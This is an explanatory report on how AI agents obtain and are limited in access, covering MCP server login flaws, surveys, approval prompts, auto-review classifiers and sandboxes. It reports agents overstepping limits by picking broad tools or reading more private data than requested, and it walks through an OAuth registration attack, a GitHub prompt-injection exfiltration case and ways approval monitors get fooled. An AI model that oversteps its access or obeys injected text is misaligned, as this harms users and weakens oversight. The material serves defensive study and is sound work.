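Many agents reach outside services through remote MCP servers, which run on the internet instead of on the user's computer. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for these servers with two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each candidate the protocol's opening message and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without requiring a login. Another 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth.

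The researchers checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 40.55% figure is not the share of servers that endanger a company. The researchers also couldn't see servers on private networks.

They then tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. The most common involved registration. A developer traditionally registers an app with a service by hand before anyone can connect it. There are so many programs for running agents that many MCP servers let a program register itself. An attacker can abuse this in four steps:

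1. The attacker registers a program and gives the attacker's own web address as the place to send approvals. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any address.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the service's real login page.
3. The victim logs in and clicks "Allow." On 72 of the servers, the page didn't show where the approval would go.
4. The server sends a one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

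Zhou and colleagues found 325 flaws in all and told the vendors about those with practical consequences. Several vendors acknowledged the reports, and nine flaws received CVE numbers, seven of them for the registration problem. A CVE number records a flaw but doesn't mean that anyone has fixed it.

The finding that all 119 servers had flaws doesn't extend to every MCP server, because the researchers tested only servers that allowed automatic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. They also had to leave out 316 servers because strict company access controls prevented testing, and those servers were probably safer. Still, the flaws fit the protocol's history. The first MCP specification, in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the required framework for logins over the web, but developers had already begun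 building servers without it.

Connecting an agent to an MCP server can also leak credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked. Some of the others may also work, since GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret. The 8.8% can't be compared with the 64% to 77% of leaked keys that still worked in GitGuardian's retests, which included only keys that had worked at first. GitGuardian partly blames the leaks on popular setup guides that tell users to paste a key into the configuration file.

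Default settings create more long-lived keys. In Datadog's 2026 survey, more than one in five organizations used AI models hosted by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Of those using Amazon's Bedrock service, 17% used long-lived Bedrock keys, while nearly half of those using Google's Gemini used long-lived keys for Gemini. Among Microsoft's customers, 97% keep its default keys, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts keys whether or not anyone uses them. These keys give access to the AI model, and a thief could resell that access. An agent's other credentials determine what it can do to a company's files.

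*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the permissions themselves. It examined 2,660 public GitHub projects with settings for coding agents. In 67 projects (2.5%), the settings let an agent run almost anything, such as any Python program, without asking. In 101 (3.8%), a "skill," which is a reusable package of instructions for an agent, approved broad use of tools in advance. At least one of these grants appeared in 165 projects (6.2%).

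Those shares are much lower than the surveys would suggest, partly because many of the projects had no settings file that could hold a broad grant. Of the 533 projects that had settings or similar files, 12.6% had a broad grant in them. Developers can also keep permissions in unpublished personal settings, and an agent that runs as its user gets broad access without any entry in a file. Kapner and colleagues counted declared permissions and did not measure harm, and some teams may have made broad grants deliberately in an isolated test environment.

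A more common weakness was that 24.5% of the projects that connected to MCP servers didn't specify which version of the server software to run. An attacker who took over the software could publish a malicious version that agents would then run, much as build pipelines ran the altered tj-actions component.

### Agents use broad access when they have it

An unneeded permission is less of a risk if the agent doesn't use it. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents avoid such permissions in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could complete it. For instance, an agent looking up a meeting might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that searches the whole workspace, including mail and files.

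Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks without first trying a suitable narrow one. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

GPT-5.2 chose broad tools more often after narrow ones failed. In tests that simulated brief faults in the narrow tools, such as a lost connection, it chose a broad tool immediately in 5 tasks, after one narrow tool had failed in 13 more, and after two had failed in another 35. If the agent's token doesn't allow the broad action, the agent has to retry or stop.

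*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when agents read private data. All seven models tested retrieved more than the user's request authorized, and the vagueness of the request was the best predictor of how much more. Both studies used artificial tasks without an attacker, so they show what agents tend to do with access they don't need, but not how often this causes harm at real companies.

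### What the surveys asked

The Cloud Security Alliance survey that Baron describes had 228 respondents in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. One question asked how the organization typically represents an agent's identity when the agent acts, and respondents could give several answers:

- 52% used an identity for an application or other automated workload.
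- 43% used a shared service account.
- 36% gave the agent its own dedicated identity.
- 31% let it act as a human user.
- 12% were unsure.

These are shares of organizations, not of agents, so a company with one agent on a shared account and 50 on dedicated identities would appear in both groups. Some answers may describe plans, since 18% of respondents said their organization used no agents.

The most quoted result is that 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. This measures opinion, and 53% agreed only "somewhat." Respondents also answered a more specific question about what usually determines an agent's access. Only 18% named the agent's own permissions, while 23% named those of the person making the request.

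Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, commissioned the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) to survey 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were using or considering agents. Cequence's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much access, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 61% were therefore confident without enforcing least privilege. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, so the contrast is a little weaker than it looks.

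In the EMA survey, 54.5% said they required and enforced a unique identity for every agent. This seems to conflict with the 36% in Baron's report who used dedicated identities at all. EMA's respondents came from larger organizations, which may have more mature controls. They were also describing their own organization's enforcement, which people tend to portray favorably.

In Syskit's survey, only 43% of respondents said they had completed a thorough review of permissions before introducing an AI tool such as Copilot. The rest had done a partial review or none. Just 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. As in the EMA survey, confidence was high. Although 83% said they knew exactly who could see sensitive data, only 4% could produce a full list for an auditor within an hour.

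All of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they asked about. Answers about specific actions, such as whether a review took place, are more reliable than those about confidence or general risk, but respondents still may not know what every team has done.

The surveys also differ on how often agents cause trouble, largely because they measure different things. One is a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the AI security company Zenity commissioned and the alliance announced in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).

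| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Teleport (2026) | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | An incident related to an agent in the past year | 65% |
| EMA, for Cequence | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
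| Zorz, 1,100 respondents | An AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | about 75% |

EMA's 65% figure seems to include many near misses. It is roughly the sum of the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable effect on their organization and the 35.6% who caught the problem before it did real harm.

### Why 76% against 17% does not show that narrow access works

In December 2025, Eleven Market Research surveyed 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders for Teleport, which sells software that controls access to servers and other infrastructure. Organizations that gave AI systems too much access had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that applied least privilege. In *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) writes that least privilege "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x."

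Teleport's summary doesn't give the size of the two groups, but they can be estimated from the overall incident rate of 59%. If every organization is in one of the two groups and *x* is the share with too much access, then 76*x* + 17(1 − *x*) = 59, so *x* is about 71%. That is roughly 146 organizations with too much access and 59 with least privilege, and about 10 of those 59 had an incident. The gap in incident rates is much too large to be due to chance, though there is a more important concern about the comparison.

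Organizations that use AI heavily probably give it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. In a hypothetical group of 200 organizations, 140 are heavy users and 60 are light users. Whatever access they allow, 80% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users have an incident. If 130 of the heavy users and 10 of the light users give AI too much access, 75% of the organizations that give too much access would have an incident, compared with 22% of the others, even though access had no effect.

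Teleport found that organizations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, against 33% for the rest. Pitts suggests that the confident organizations have deployed more complex systems. That could also explain the link between access and incidents.

An incident could also change how respondents judge their AI system's permissions. A manager whose AI system has just damaged a server is likely to conclude that it had too much access, even if a manager with the same settings and no accident may consider them reasonable. In addition, 24 of the 59 percentage points are incidents that respondents suspected but couldn't confirm, and organizations that monitor permissions closely may be better at ruling out such suspicions.

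Least privilege very likely reduces harm, since an agent can't delete a database it can't reach. But it's impossible to tell from Teleport's survey by how much. A company could get a better estimate by narrowing the access of some of its agents, chosen at random, and comparing the number and cost of their incidents with those of the rest.

### Cases in which access set the damage

In one case that Zhou and colleagues found, a company had built an MCP server so that its agents could look up customer records. The company intended the server for internal use but put it on the internet without a login. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers told the company and obtained the identifier CVE-2025-61510.

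A login would have kept strangers out, but the tool could still have searched every record, even though an agent answering one customer's question needs only one. An employee's agent that misread a request, or followed instructions in a customer's message, could have retrieved the same data after logging in correctly.

Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 that did involve hostile text, in which attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one, it found instructions to use a second tool to copy data out of the developer's private repositories. The attackers needed no access to those repositories because the assistant already had it. If the assistant's token had been limited to the public repository, it would have had no private data to send.

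Shen and colleagues call this a real-world incident but don't name a victim, and they also accept laboratory demonstrations as evidence for the threats they list. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the method works than that anyone lost data to it.

The damage an attacker could have done through the login flaws in the study by Zhou and colleagues depended on what each token gave access to. One affected server let coding agents read a company's application errors. Another let them manage databases, including running queries and changing the databases' structure. A third let them create, change and delete documents in a workspace. In each case, an attacker could have taken over the account of a user who clicked a link. At the first company that would have exposed error reports, while at the second it could have exposed or destroyed the data in the databases. The researchers stopped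 before touching any real user's account.

Correcting the login stops new thefts, but, as with Drift, somebody also has to revoke the tokens already issued.

### Old problem or new one?

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Datadog similarly writes that AI changes "the speed and scale of cloud security, but not its fundamentals." The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who’s Behind That Action?* (2026) agrees that companies have struggled with these access problems for years, but adds that agents use their permissions actively and at machine speed.

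Most of the evidence on how agents get their access supports this view. Shared accounts, old file permissions, keys in configuration files and forgotten pilots all existed before agents. The remedies are also familiar. For example, a company that had already cleaned up its file sharing would face much less risk from Copilot.

Others think agents add new risks. RK (2026) points out in *AI agents are exposing a security gap* that a person used to read a chatbot's answer before anything happened, whereas agents now read live data and change other systems, sometimes with no human involved. Shen and colleagues say this creates a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. Anyone who controls text that an agent reads can influence what it does without altering any code.

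Prompt injection has precedents in older software, so saying it has "no direct equivalent" is too strong. A Word macro could also carry a stranger's instructions inside an ordinary document and run with the reader's access. In the Capital One breach, the intruder tricked a program into using permissions that the intruder didn't have, which security specialists have long called the confused deputy problem.

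Office can recognize a macro and block it while still showing the document, and Amazon could require a session token that attackers can't trick most applications into requesting. Agents are harder to protect because their instructions and the content they read arrive as the same kind of text, so there is no separate part to block. A support agent would be safe from customers' messages if it stopped reading them, but then it couldn't do its job.

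The other claim, which Nandakumara makes in Zorz's article, is that nobody can list an agent's needs in advance. Nandakumara adds that people don't want to disrupt the workflow that made the agent useful. The claim about needs is true of a general assistant, which might have to book a flight one day and check a contract the next, but much less true of an agent that summarizes one mailbox. Zhang and colleagues found that vague requests lead to more unnecessary access. This suggests that part of the uncertainty comes from how people assign the work, which they can change.

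Many organizations haven't tried to list what their agents are permitted to do. Most of the 1,100 respondents in Zorz's article agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, making it the least popular choice. Human oversight, outside containment, and instructions and limits built into the AI itself were among the most popular, although prompt injection works by getting an agent to ignore such instructions.

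Cosgrove and Datadog are right about where most excess access comes from, and removing it would prevent a good deal of harm. But the support agent in the example would still leak contracts, because it needed all three of its permissions. For agents like that, a company has to decide which permissions to allow together, and may have to split the work between two agents so that the one reading strangers' mail can't open the contracts.

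## How agent permissions are being cut back

A company can use approval prompts, automatic reviewers and sandboxes to check or confine what an agent does. It can also give the agent narrower credentials that expire sooner. Of these measures, only the credential limits help once a thief has stolen a token, as in the Drift breach, because the thief doesn't go through the agent.

### Approval prompts and the rules that silence them

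Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they read some requests. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of carelessness. Its 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their own code wasn't at stake,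 so developers at work may be more careful.

Many users write rules to stop permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is nearly as broad, because it could delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

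OpenAI found the same habit among users of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python." One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with its restrictions off. Users created these rules to finish a short-term task, but the rules stay in force afterward.

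### Choices between "once" and "always"

People might grant less if the prompt offered something between a single approval and a permanent one. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a program called ConLeash that does this for MCP tools. Suppose an agent asks to search a sales folder for prices. ConLeash works as follows:

1. It describes the request by what the agent will read, where the data will go, how sensitive the data is and what the action will change.
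2. It offers the user several limits, such as this file only or the whole sales folder.
3. It turns the user's choice into a rule and allows later requests that fall within it.
4. If the agent tries to search the user's entire home directory, ConLeash asks again.

The user can also use ordinary language to ban actions, such as sending files from outside the project to strangers. The ban overrides any approval.

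Li and colleagues tested ConLeash with 16 people, 13 of whom said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Participants chose the permanent option in 13.3% of decisions with ordinary prompts, and a permanent but limited option in 46.3% with ConLeash. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. The study was small and short, and didn't measure whether people still chose carefully after months of use.

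The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, Claude Code's automatic reviewer flagged six, and "Always Allow" flagged none. The comparison favors ConLeash because the researchers labeled the sessions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. The automatic reviewer looks for dangerous actions, and many of the 291 may have been harmless.

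ConLeash adds a delay because a language model takes 4.7 seconds to classify each new request, though storing earlier results could avoid much of this. It also can't set a time limit such as "allow for today," so its rules, though narrower than the usual ones, can last just as long. The agent's underlying token still grants as much access as before.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed most approvals to another model. In Claude Code's "auto mode," a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve the action, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

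The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the people did. It did less well in March, when Anthropic tested it on 52 subtler cases, all real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. It missed nine of them (17%), though with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews each action carefully.

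Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, their percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

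In another test, all 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves.

Auto mode ignores existing permission rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier. The debt from these rules remains, though, because they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches modes.

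OpenAI's version, described in *Auto-review*, also changes who approves an action without giving the agent any new permission. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer into approving commands and that it should not be treated as a guarantee of security.

### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a program can do, whatever the agent decides. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the current project, and blocks the network by default, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Codex also starts with the network off and usually can't touch anything outside the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

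These limits work even when an attacker has fooled the agent. A hidden instruction may get it to read a private key, but without a network connection the agent can't easily send the key anywhere. A support agent has to send replies, so its sandbox can't block that way of sending data out.

Commands that stay inside the limits can run without a prompt. The three companies that have published figures on this measured different things:

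- Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's own use.
- Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than others.
- In an illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three led to a question for the user.

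None of these figures measures harm. Fewer prompts might help people pay attention to the ones that remain, but Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The main drawback is that ordinary work often needs something outside the limits. Betts and colleagues found that even basic tests can require unexpected access. Cursor's agents kept retrying blocked commands until the company changed the error messages to show which limit had blocked the command. About a third of requests on supported systems now run in the sandbox. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex connect to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

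A sandbox can immediately restrict an agent, even one set up a year ago. However, it doesn't revoke any credentials, and an agent that can read the whole disk can still find old keys there.

### When "the least access" has more than one answer

Narrower scopes limit what anyone holding a token can do with it, but least privilege doesn't always determine a single scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that a task may have several minimal grants, none of which contains another.

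A permission grant is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. A task can have more than one minimal grant. For example, if a task needs only operation 1, and the only two grants available allow operations 1 and 2 and operations 1 and 3 respectively, both are minimal.

Xu found such cases in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For example, an agent that needs to read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two minimal permissions.

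| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The bigquery permission covers fewer services, but a fooled agent could use it to do more damage to the data in them. The other permission allows fewer changes but lets the agent read far more of the company's cloud. Each permission satisfies the rule "grant the least" in one respect, so the rule doesn't determine which to choose.

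The company therefore also needs a rule for which harm to avoid first. If it worries most that an agent will destroy data, it could choose the permission that allows the fewest changes, using the number of services to break ties, and would then pick the read-only permission. A company more worried about leaks could reverse the order and choose bigquery. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Google could also remove the need to choose by offering a permission limited to the operations the two share, which would still cover the task.

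About 30% of the tasks that Xu generated from Microsoft's tables had more than one minimal grant in the two main permission modes, compared with 3.2% of tasks based on Google's. These rates describe the tables, so real agents may have to choose between minimal grants more or less often.

A simple risk score doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft rates permissions from 1 to 4, and it gives a 4 to two permissions that both allow listing and creating app permissions, although one allows 355 operations and the other 11. The number of operations can also mislead, since an agent that can create app permissions may be dangerous with only 11.

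Xu also asked six AI models to choose the grant with the least additional authority from lists that included unnecessarily large ones. They chose a minimal grant 99% of the time. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Models can evidently avoid obviously excessive grants when told to, but a company shouldn't leave the final choice to them.

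### Asking for more access only when needed

In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for agents to request scopes in stages instead of receiving them all at the start. An agent might begin with permission to list files. If it later tries to share one, the server rejects the request and identifies the missing scope. The agent's software then asks for a new token, and the user can approve or decline.

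Choosing the narrowest permission at each step of a task doesn't seem to lead to broader access in the end. Xu simulated 23,448 multi-step tasks with Google's permissions, and this approach produced the smallest possible total access in about 99% of them.

Requesting scopes only when an agent needs them interrupts the user more often. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that servers request related scopes together, which means granting some before the agent needs them. If a server doesn't specify which scopes are necessary, the agent's software requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the guidance, developers should keep that list short, but if they include every scope, the user is again asked to approve them all.

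Under the protocol's authorization rules, the software should also combine its old scopes with the new ones so that it keeps its existing access. The rules don't specify when to drop scopes, so an agent that needed to delete a file once in March may still be able to delete files in June. They also don't narrow a broad token that a server issued earlier, and authorization remains optional in MCP.

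### Separate identities and delegation

If an agent uses its owner's account, an organization can't narrow the agent's access without also restricting the owner, so the agent needs a separate identity. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The machine gets a token with reduced scope for one session, and Anthropic says this token can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials. Trusted publishing in build pipelines works similarly.

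MCP's rules forbid a server from accepting a token issued for a different service, which prevents one token from giving access to every service. But OAuth records consent only when the user grants access, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later.

The record of who authorized what gets worse when one agent passes work to another. Suppose a manager's agent can read all contracts and asks a second agent to find one contract's renewal date. The first agent could hand over its own token, but that would let the second agent read every contract. It could also exchange the token for a new one, but Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP* that the new token carries no record of how authority passed from the manager to the second agent. The first agent can't narrow an OAuth token itself, because only the service that issues the tokens can do that.

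Prakash proposes a token that works like a chain of signed notes. The manager signs the first, which sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the work on. The first agent adds a note that limits the second agent to reading one contract. Each agent can narrow the authority it received, and the contract store rejects the token if any note widens that authority. The store can also trace who delegated the task to whom.

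In tests by Prakash, its inventor, the system rejected all 600 attacks and added 2.35 milliseconds to a trial with several agents, less than 0.1% of the total running time. The new tokens would be useful only if services adopted them. A fooled agent could still misuse whatever its note allowed, so the contract store would be safe only if the first agent had narrowed the access sensibly. Old OAuth tokens would keep working until somebody revoked them.

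Companies can manage agents' connections centrally. In June 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project finished an extension that lets an organization control access to MCP servers through its existing login system. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that an administrator approves a connection once and employees get access through the groups they already belong to. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, was offering this in a private test in July.

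This spares employees a series of consent screens and should make access easier to see and withdraw. It could also increase the number of unneeded permissions. If an administrator approves a connection for a department of 200 people and 30 of them use it, the other 170 have access they would never have requested.

### What vendors changed, and for whom

| Date | Change | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Cursor 2.0 runs agents' commands in a sandbox | Teams and enterprises had to wait |
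| November 2025 | MCP adds requests for scopes in stages | Software that adopts the revision |
| April 2026 | Codex offers automatic review | Users who choose it |
| June 2026 | MCP completes central authorization | Organizations and services that adopt it |
| August 2026 | Claude Code makes auto mode the default | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October 2026 | Most Claude apps make auto mode the default | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |

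Only the Cursor and Claude changes altered a default setting, and both reduced interruptions. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company chose a sandbox over more detailed lists of allowed commands because broad entries gave agents more permission than intended. Neither change reduces the access that an agent's tokens grant.

The new Claude default should spread quickly because sessions are short, unlike storage buckets, which can last for years. It doesn't replace an administrator's default, and users who had chosen another mode may only get a prompt to switch. Enterprise customers were still waiting for it in late October.

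Microsoft's and Salesforce's newer rules on third-party apps also apply to agents that connect as such apps. They leave most earlier approvals in place.

### Finding and removing old grants

None of these changes removes the tokens and rules that people have already created. For that, a company has to review them, beginning with a list of its agents. For each one, the reviewer needs to know:

- who is responsible for it and which account it uses;
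- which tokens it holds, with their scopes, expiry dates and last use;
- which text from outsiders it reads, and where it can send data.

Settings files supply only part of the list of an agent's permissions. The reviewer then compares the scopes with the logs, ideally covering a full year, asks the owner about anything unused, and revokes what nobody can justify. Finally, the reviewer must consider the permissions together, because three permissions that are each in use can still, in combination, let an agent leak a contract.

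Reviewing and revoking grants takes staff time and will sometimes break an agent that people rely on. A manager who has to confirm 300 grants by Friday may also approve nearly all of them, much as Claude Code's users do when prompted to approve commands. Counting completed reviews would hide this, so a company should record how many excess grants it had before the review, how many it revoked and how many had returned six months later.

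Official rules on access reviews predate AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, which includes regularly reviewing privileges and removing those no longer needed. Each organization decides how often to do this. CISA's directive of June 2026 sets firm deadlines, but only for software flaws.

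## Why organizations wait, and what makes them act

There is no official deadline for removing an AI agent's unneeded permissions, so the decision depends on what the responsible person or company would gain or lose. Researchers have studied this kind of choice for about 25 years, and their explanations account for much of the delay in dealing with macros, storage buckets and leaked keys.

### When someone else bears the loss

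The computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that many security failures come from bad incentives, not a lack of technology. One example was fraud at cash machines. In the US, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong, so bank staff had little reason to take complaints seriously and became careless. Anderson also relayed the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but not even $1 to stop that computer from being used to attack Amazon.

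In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Tyler Moore generalized this, writing that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. They noted that British banks had spent more on security than American ones but had more fraud.

Leaked keys can harm people who have no control over them. El Yadmani and colleagues report that a key to a Toyota database sat in public code for almost five years and could have exposed the personal information of 296,019 customers. Those customers couldn't have known about the key, let alone revoked it. Similarly, inside a company, a sales manager whose agent can open every file saves time each morning, while the security team has to deal with any breach.

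Competition doesn't necessarily improve security. Anderson and Moore point out that buyers won't pay extra for secure software because they can't easily tell it from insecure software. In *A Model of Information Security and Competition* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024), a company with more customers is a more attractive target for attackers, which deters some people from joining it. Better security weakens this effect, so companies compete harder for customers and prices fall. In the model, companies that compete on price therefore always provide too little security.

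### How much protection is worth buying

Some organizations wait even when they would bear the loss themselves. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002) showed in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* that a company can sensibly leave part of a risk in place. Let *v* be the probability of a breach without extra protection, *L* the loss from a breach and *S(z, v)* the probability that remains after spending *z*. The company's net benefit is

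(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

An organization should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For two broad families of curves *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*.

A simple curve shows why the limit is so low. Suppose spending z reduces the probability of a breach from v to S = v / (1 + αz), where α measures how well spending works. If a breach would cost L and x = αvL, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is (√x − 1) / x. This share peaks at 25%, when x = 4. A company with a 10% chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000, so on this curve it should spend at most $25,000. When x = 4, spending that much halves the probability of a breach to 5%, and reducing it further would cost more than it saves. If x is 1 or less, protection works so poorly that the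 company should buy none.

The 37% limit depends on strong assumptions. The company makes one decision for one period, knows its possible loss, and cares only about the average outcome, so it doesn't mind a small chance of ruin. The loss includes only what the company itself would pay. Most importantly for security, the attacker doesn't react. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest, and the defender's best level of spending is then generally well above what Gordon and Loeb's model predicts.

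The limit is also less useful for permissions than for security products, because revoking a permission costs little money. The main drawback is that something may stop working afterward.

### Waiting to see where attackers strike

Attackers do react, as they did when Microsoft blocked macros. After British banks introduced chip cards, criminals used copied cards at foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip, and fraud on purchases made without the card rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks only then began to issue PIN readers for online payments. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore ask when such waiting makes sense. Their model works in rounds:

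1. The company has several weaknesses and is unsure which is the easiest to exploit.
2. It chooses which ones to protect and pays for the protection.
3. The attacker, who knows what each attack costs, uses the cheapest one still available if it is profitable.
4. The company suffers a loss but learns which weakness to fix in the next round.
5. This continues until no remaining attack is worth the attacker's effort.

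Böhme and Moore find that the less a company knows about which of its weaknesses are worst, the fewer it should fix in advance. Say a company has ten weaknesses that cost $10,000 each to fix, and only two are worth exploiting. If it knew which two, it could fix them for $20,000. Since it doesn't, it can fix all ten for $100,000, or wait and fix only the two that are attacked. If each attack costs it $30,000, the two attacks and two fixes cost $80,000 in total, so waiting is cheaper. (These numbers are invented and simpler than those in Böhme and Moore's model.) In practice, a company would fix the weaknesses that look worst and wait on the others.

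In the example, waiting stops being cheaper once an attack costs more than $40,000. Waiting also fails if the company doesn't notice the attack, because then it learns nothing from it. Salesloft's intruders were in its systems for more than four months before they used the stolen tokens. A later fix can't bring back stolen data, and an attacker may exploit the second weakness before the company fixes the first.

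Waiting can also seem cheaper than fixing everything only because customers bear part of the losses. If each attack causes $60,000 in losses and customers bear half, the company loses only $30,000 per attack and waits, even though the attacks and fixes together cost $140,000 and fixing everything would have cost $100,000.

### Advice that takes more time than it saves

The person who has to do the work may also have good reason to skip it, as Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Herley valued an hour from each of the 180 million US internet users at $2.6 billion in total, using twice the minimum wage. At that rate, if everyone spent one minute a day checking web addresses to avoid fake login pages, it would cost about $15.9 billion a year. Direct losses from such pages were around $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, so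 avoiding those losses alone didn't justify following advice that took a user more than about 80 seconds a year.

A few victims lose much more than the average, and an employee's mistake can cost an employer far more than 33 cents. But Herley's point applies well to approval prompts. A developer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has learned that reading the next one is probably a waste of time. Asking for approval less often might change that expectation, but telling developers to be more careful doesn't.

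### When removing a permission pays

The same comparison works for a single permission. Removing it costs the time to review it, *c*, plus the chance *q* of breaking a process times the cost *B* of the breakage. It avoids a possible breach with loss *L* for as many years, *T*, as the permission would otherwise have stayed. Removal pays if it lowers the yearly probability of a breach by more than

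p = (c + qB) / (T × L)

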